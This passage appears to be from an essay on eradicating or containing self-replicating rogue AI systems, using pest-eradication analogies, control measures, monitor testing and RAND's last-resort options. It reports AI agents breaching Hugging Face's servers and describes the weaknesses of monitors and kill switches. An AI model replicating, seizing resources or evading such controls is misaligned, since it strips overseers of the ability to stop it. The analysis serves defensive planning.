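Developers can also make holdings expire. A credential that lasts six hours stops working after that, even if no investigator learns that an agent stole it. Server contracts that a person has to renew and spending allowances that lapse would work the same way. Expiry is particularly useful against holdings that a search is likely to miss, except for stored weights.

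### Choosing what to remove

A shutdown plan has to remove a set of holdings that the AI system's remaining holdings cannot replace. In the worked example, the smallest such sets under the original rules were the weights alone, compute plus money, and compute plus the ally. Which set to target depends on what defenders can reach.

Suppose they have a 90% chance of seizing all the compute, 80% of freezing all the money, 50% of removing every ally and 20% of deleting all the weights, with each outcome independent of the others. The table shows the chance that the system never runs again.

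| Target | Original five rules | If allies also donate money |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 20% | 20% |
| Compute and money | 72% | 0% |
| Compute and allies | 45% | 45% |
| Compute, money and allies | 81% | 45% |
| All four | 85% | 56% |

Under the original rules, compute and money are clearly the best pair to target. But if allies would donate money, seizing both would achieve nothing lasting, and defenders might not know that allies would do this. Trying to seize all four resources protects defenders against some of their mistakes, although if they believed their chance of success was 85%, it would really be 56%.

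Removing more also harms more bystanders. The British campaign against muskrats trapped seven other animals for every muskrat, including otters and thousands of water voles. A cloud provider that closed every account resembling the AI system's would cut off some ordinary customers, and freezing an ally's bank account might ruin someone the system had deceived. One of the rules in Byrom and Parkes's *Applying the seven rules for eradication to pest-free New Zealand* is that a campaign should have no net adverse effects.

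The best target also depends on the kind of system. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents made of text files. For these agents, the best target is their access to models rather than the files.

### Removing it all together

Defenders have to revoke every member of the chosen set before the system can use one to replace another. In Palisade's tests, a successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If defenders spread the revocations over three hours, one surviving copy would have time for three to six replications in a row. The operation against Gameover Zeus worked partly because defenders took over both of the botnet's communication channels at once.

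Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* distinguishes campaigns that rely on one operation, such as dropping poison bait to kill an island's rats, from campaigns that remove animals in many rounds. A single operation depends on planning because everything has to go right on the day, so its managers need start rules, the conditions that must hold before they go ahead.

On Macquarie Island in 2010, bad weather grounded the helicopters during the only weeks when vulnerable birds were absent, so managers postponed the operation. On Lehua Island in Hawaii, planning and official approvals were so far advanced that managers went ahead in poor conditions. Unexpected rain had produced plenty of food for the rats, and the attempt failed.

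For an AI system, the start rules might require that every hosting company has staff on call, that courts have signed the necessary orders and that police know where the allies are. If one country's orders are not ready, defenders face the same choice as the managers on Lehua. But postponing is worse for them than it was for the managers on Macquarie, because an AI system could grow considerably in a few weeks.

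### Acting early or waiting for a fuller list

Bomford and O'Brien recommend starting early, while the population occupies a small area and before people get used to living with it. But defenders who act on an incomplete list may only warn the system that they are looking for it.

Suppose a system has 20 copies and investigators have located none of them. Each copy starts another at a rate of 0.02 per day, so the population doubles about every 35 days. Investigators locate each copy at a rate of 0.10 per day. If removing a copy does not alert the others, defenders should remove each one as soon as they locate it, which would give them an 88% chance of removing all the copies within 60 days.

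Suppose the first removal does alert the other copies, and they hide so well that investigators never find another. Defenders then get only one strike and have to leave every copy running until they make it. The table gives the average result, assuming investigators have to locate each new copy separately.

| Day of the strike | Copies in existence | Share located | Copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
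| 0 | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| 14 | 26 | 68% | 9 |
| 27 | 34 | 80% | 7 |
| 60 | 66 | 83% | 11 |
| 90 | 121 | 83% | 20 |

The best day to strike is about day 27. If defenders wait until day 60, they locate a slightly larger share of the copies but miss four more, because the number of copies has almost doubled. Defenders who judge their readiness by the percentage they have located would wait too long.

Defenders would miss seven copies even on the best day, so changing the conditions would help them more than perfecting the timing. If cloud providers halved the system's growth rate by quietly slowing the approval of new accounts for everyone, the best day would be about day 42, and defenders would miss three copies. If watching a located copy also revealed every copy it started, waiting would keep helping, and by day 60 investigators would have an 88% chance of having located every copy.

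Waiting carries risks that the table doesn't include. If the system has a 1% chance each day of discovering the investigation, it has a 24% chance of discovering it by day 27. The copies may also do harm in the meantime. Defenders who believe that a system is about to release a disease or disable a power grid should act at once on whatever list they have.

### Watching for regrowth and deciding when to stop

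Finding no sign of the system after a strike does not show that it is gone. Landcare Research describes the same problem after aerial poisoning of pests. Managers either search the whole area again, which is expensive, or wait until any survivors have multiplied enough to be obvious.

Campaigns that proceed in rounds give managers more information, because they can see how many animals a given effort removes in each round and where. On San Nicolas Island in California, a team trapped most of the feral cats over a year and used trapping records, searches for tracks and cameras to estimate how many were left. The team calculated a 95% chance that one to four cats remained, and it found and removed two more.

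Defenders could make a similar calculation for an AI system. Suppose that after the strike they think there is a 50% chance that nothing survived, a 40% chance that an active copy did, and a 10% chance that only a dormant copy did. Each month, their monitoring has a 40% chance of detecting an active copy and no chance of detecting a dormant one. After six months with no sign of the system, the chance that an active copy remains falls to about 3%, and the chance that only a dormant copy remains rises to about 16% because the silence has nearly ruled out an active one.

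Defenders could then reasonably end the intensive search, but they would need to continue less expensive monitoring for as long as somebody might restart a dormant copy. They would also need to notice a restart quickly. Byrom and Parkes recommend that managers be able to detect survivors and deal with them before they multiply. If copies double every 35 days and defenders take 105 days to notice, one restarted copy could become about eight.

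If the system returns, defenders have to repeat the whole process with a new inventory. That inventory should include whatever the system used to come back and any route by which it regained a holding that defenders thought it had lost for good. The second attempt will probably be harder, because the copies that were easy to remove will already be gone.

### What companies have built

OpenAI revised its emergency response after the Hugging Face incident. Automated monitors examine models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company expects those staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

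Under the rule, staff now pause when they are unsure. In June, they had traced suspicious activity to a test and let it continue. Half an hour also seems short enough to make a difference in an intrusion like July's, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrative control over several groups of servers.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate after learning what the agents had done, so the monitoring may give less warning of a different kind of incident.

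People still have to carry out a pause. OpenAI is building a system that automatically stops a test if nobody answers an alert, and tools that can halt every run of a particular task or type of agent. It is also defining who may order a pause, isolate systems and approve a restart. These measures apply to machines that OpenAI controls.

A pause also depends on monitoring that detects the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten tries and caught only eight in all ten. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The simulated attacks were deliberately difficult, so these figures do not show how often the monitoring would miss an ordinary failure.

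MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells an Agent Kill Switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This is close to the separate revocation that a shutdown plan requires, but it can only block credentials that the customer manages. An agent with its own wallet and a server rented elsewhere would keep both.

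In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that advanced AI chips should stop working without a valid licence. If the licences had to be renewed regularly, stolen and hidden chips would eventually stop too, even if defenders had not found them.

The think tank acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in all cutting-edge chips. Even then, licensing would not affect a small model running on television boxes.

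### What governments can require

Companies have made some of the most important decisions voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. A shutdown plan that relies on such promises could fail if a company changes its policy.

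The US government has also used legal force, as with the export-control directive on Claude Fable 5. The directive worked because Anthropic complied and ran the model on servers it controlled. An order to the developer would not affect a copy on somebody else's servers, so authorities would also need powers over hosting companies, payment companies and the owners of infected machines.

Bomford and O'Brien say hunters need a legal right to enter private property, because one landowner who refuses can shelter the last breeding animals. The law can also restrict the method. When the US Navy began shooting goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, an animal welfare group sued, and the navy had to switch to non-lethal methods, which did not work. Defenders should find out before an incident whether a court would let them delete software from other people's machines, as German police did with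 Emotet.

### Three last resorts

If an AI system had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider measures that do not require a list of its holdings. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, assesses three such measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that one detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

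Many computers might survive the electromagnetic pulses from nuclear detonations. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and large computing facilities may be well shielded. The pulses could also wreck power grids that people need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack on them and retaliate.

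Shutting down the internet would stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- **Disrupting the routing of traffic** would require control over most of the largest network companies, many of them outside the United States.
- **Disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses** looks more practical, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters on US territory. But other servers keep copies of the records, so many lookups would continue for about a day. A capable AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly.
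- **Physically disconnecting the network** would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 undersea cables that are in use or planned, and many private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key cables could disrupt most traffic but would not stop it completely.

These measures would give defenders time by slowing the system's growth, but they would not remove any running copies. Defenders would then have to find the copies without using the internet themselves.

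The remaining option is to fight the system with other AI. One kind of tool would spread across computers and use up the capacity that the rogue system needs, while another would find and delete its copies. Defenders could run these tools in well-equipped data centres, whereas the rogue system might have to use whatever compute it could find. But a tool independent enough to win might also escape human control, and restrictions to prevent that might make it too weak.

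Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, though he calls them highly speculative. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it expected AI models would soon do most security work, including defence against other models. This makes the tools less speculative than they were in 2025, but defending one's own network is easier than pursuing an AI system across other people's networks.

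He concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable, and that prevention and advance coordination matter more. He considers only an extreme case, in which the system is already global and highly capable. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which would probably do less damage and might be enough against a weaker system.

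### An exercise in which nobody knew who was attacking

RAND also tested how people might make decisions in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first had to respond to a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, and that nobody knew the agents' motives.

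Participants favoured incompatible measures depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists, a rogue AI system or somebody else. This matters for a shutdown plan because retaliation against China could destroy the cooperation needed to remove copies from Chinese servers. Hugging Face had a mild version of the problem in July 2026, when it had to respond to an intruder without knowing which model was behind it.

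Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. They wanted backup systems for communications and critical infrastructure, and a faster way to analyse AI models and attacks, which might require help from AI companies. They also wanted a detailed plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities for one.

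Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find out what decision-makers would want to know, so it is poor evidence of how such an attack would unfold. In the scenario, the agents had already spread widely, so the participants' pessimism about removing them is unsurprising. Their disagreement over attribution is more informative because it arose before they knew AI was involved.

A plan could reduce the problem of not knowing who is behind an attack by listing actions that make sense whoever is responsible. Hosting companies can preserve logs, replace stolen credentials and isolate infected machines without knowing whether the attacker is a person or an AI system. Retaliation should wait until investigators know who is responsible.

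### Containing the survivors

Anthropic advises preparing for replicators that are "here to stay", which means accepting that some copies may never be removed. Bomford and O'Brien call the equivalent policy for animals continuing control, and they think it is usually better than attempting eradication when the essential conditions for eradication are not met. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, because people have lived with computer worms and botnets such as Sality for decades.

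Containment is a permanent expense. In an Australian nature reserve, an initial campaign to remove foxes cost about $18,000, and keeping new ones out cost about $16,000 a year. After little more than a year, keeping foxes out had cost more than removing them.

The effort needed to contain an AI system would depend on how many copies defenders tolerated. If each copy starts another at a rate of 0.12 per day, keeping the population at 100 means removing 12 copies a day, or about 4,400 a year. Keeping it at ten means removing about 440 a year. Each removal would probably take more effort when copies were rare, but defenders would still have a reason to reduce the population before trying to hold it steady.

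Constant monitoring is expensive too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. It also paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its defences, and in mid-August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. These measures were for models on the company's own servers, where it knows what is running.

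Whether containment is cheaper than eradication depends on the chance that eradication succeeds and on how much people discount future costs. Suppose containment costs $2 million a year forever and an attempt at eradication costs $30 million. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the cost of containment has a present value of $40 million, so eradication is cheaper only if its chance of success is above 75%. At 10%, the present value is only $20 million, and eradication would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed.

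That comparison treats the survivors as a nuisance. If there were also a 1% chance each year that they caused $1 billion of damage, the expected cost of leaving them would rise to $12 million a year. At a 5% discount rate, eradication would be worthwhile with only a 12.5% chance of success. The choice therefore depends mostly on how dangerous the survivors are, and defenders would have to reconsider it whenever the survivors could get better models or cheaper chips.

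Governments could also combine the two policies. The reserve in Australia aimed to remove every fox inside its boundaries and kept baiting the land around it. Defenders could likewise remove an AI system completely from hospitals, power grids and large data centres, guard the connections to those networks, and tolerate some weak copies on household devices. They would have to pay for the guarding as long as the copies outside kept running.
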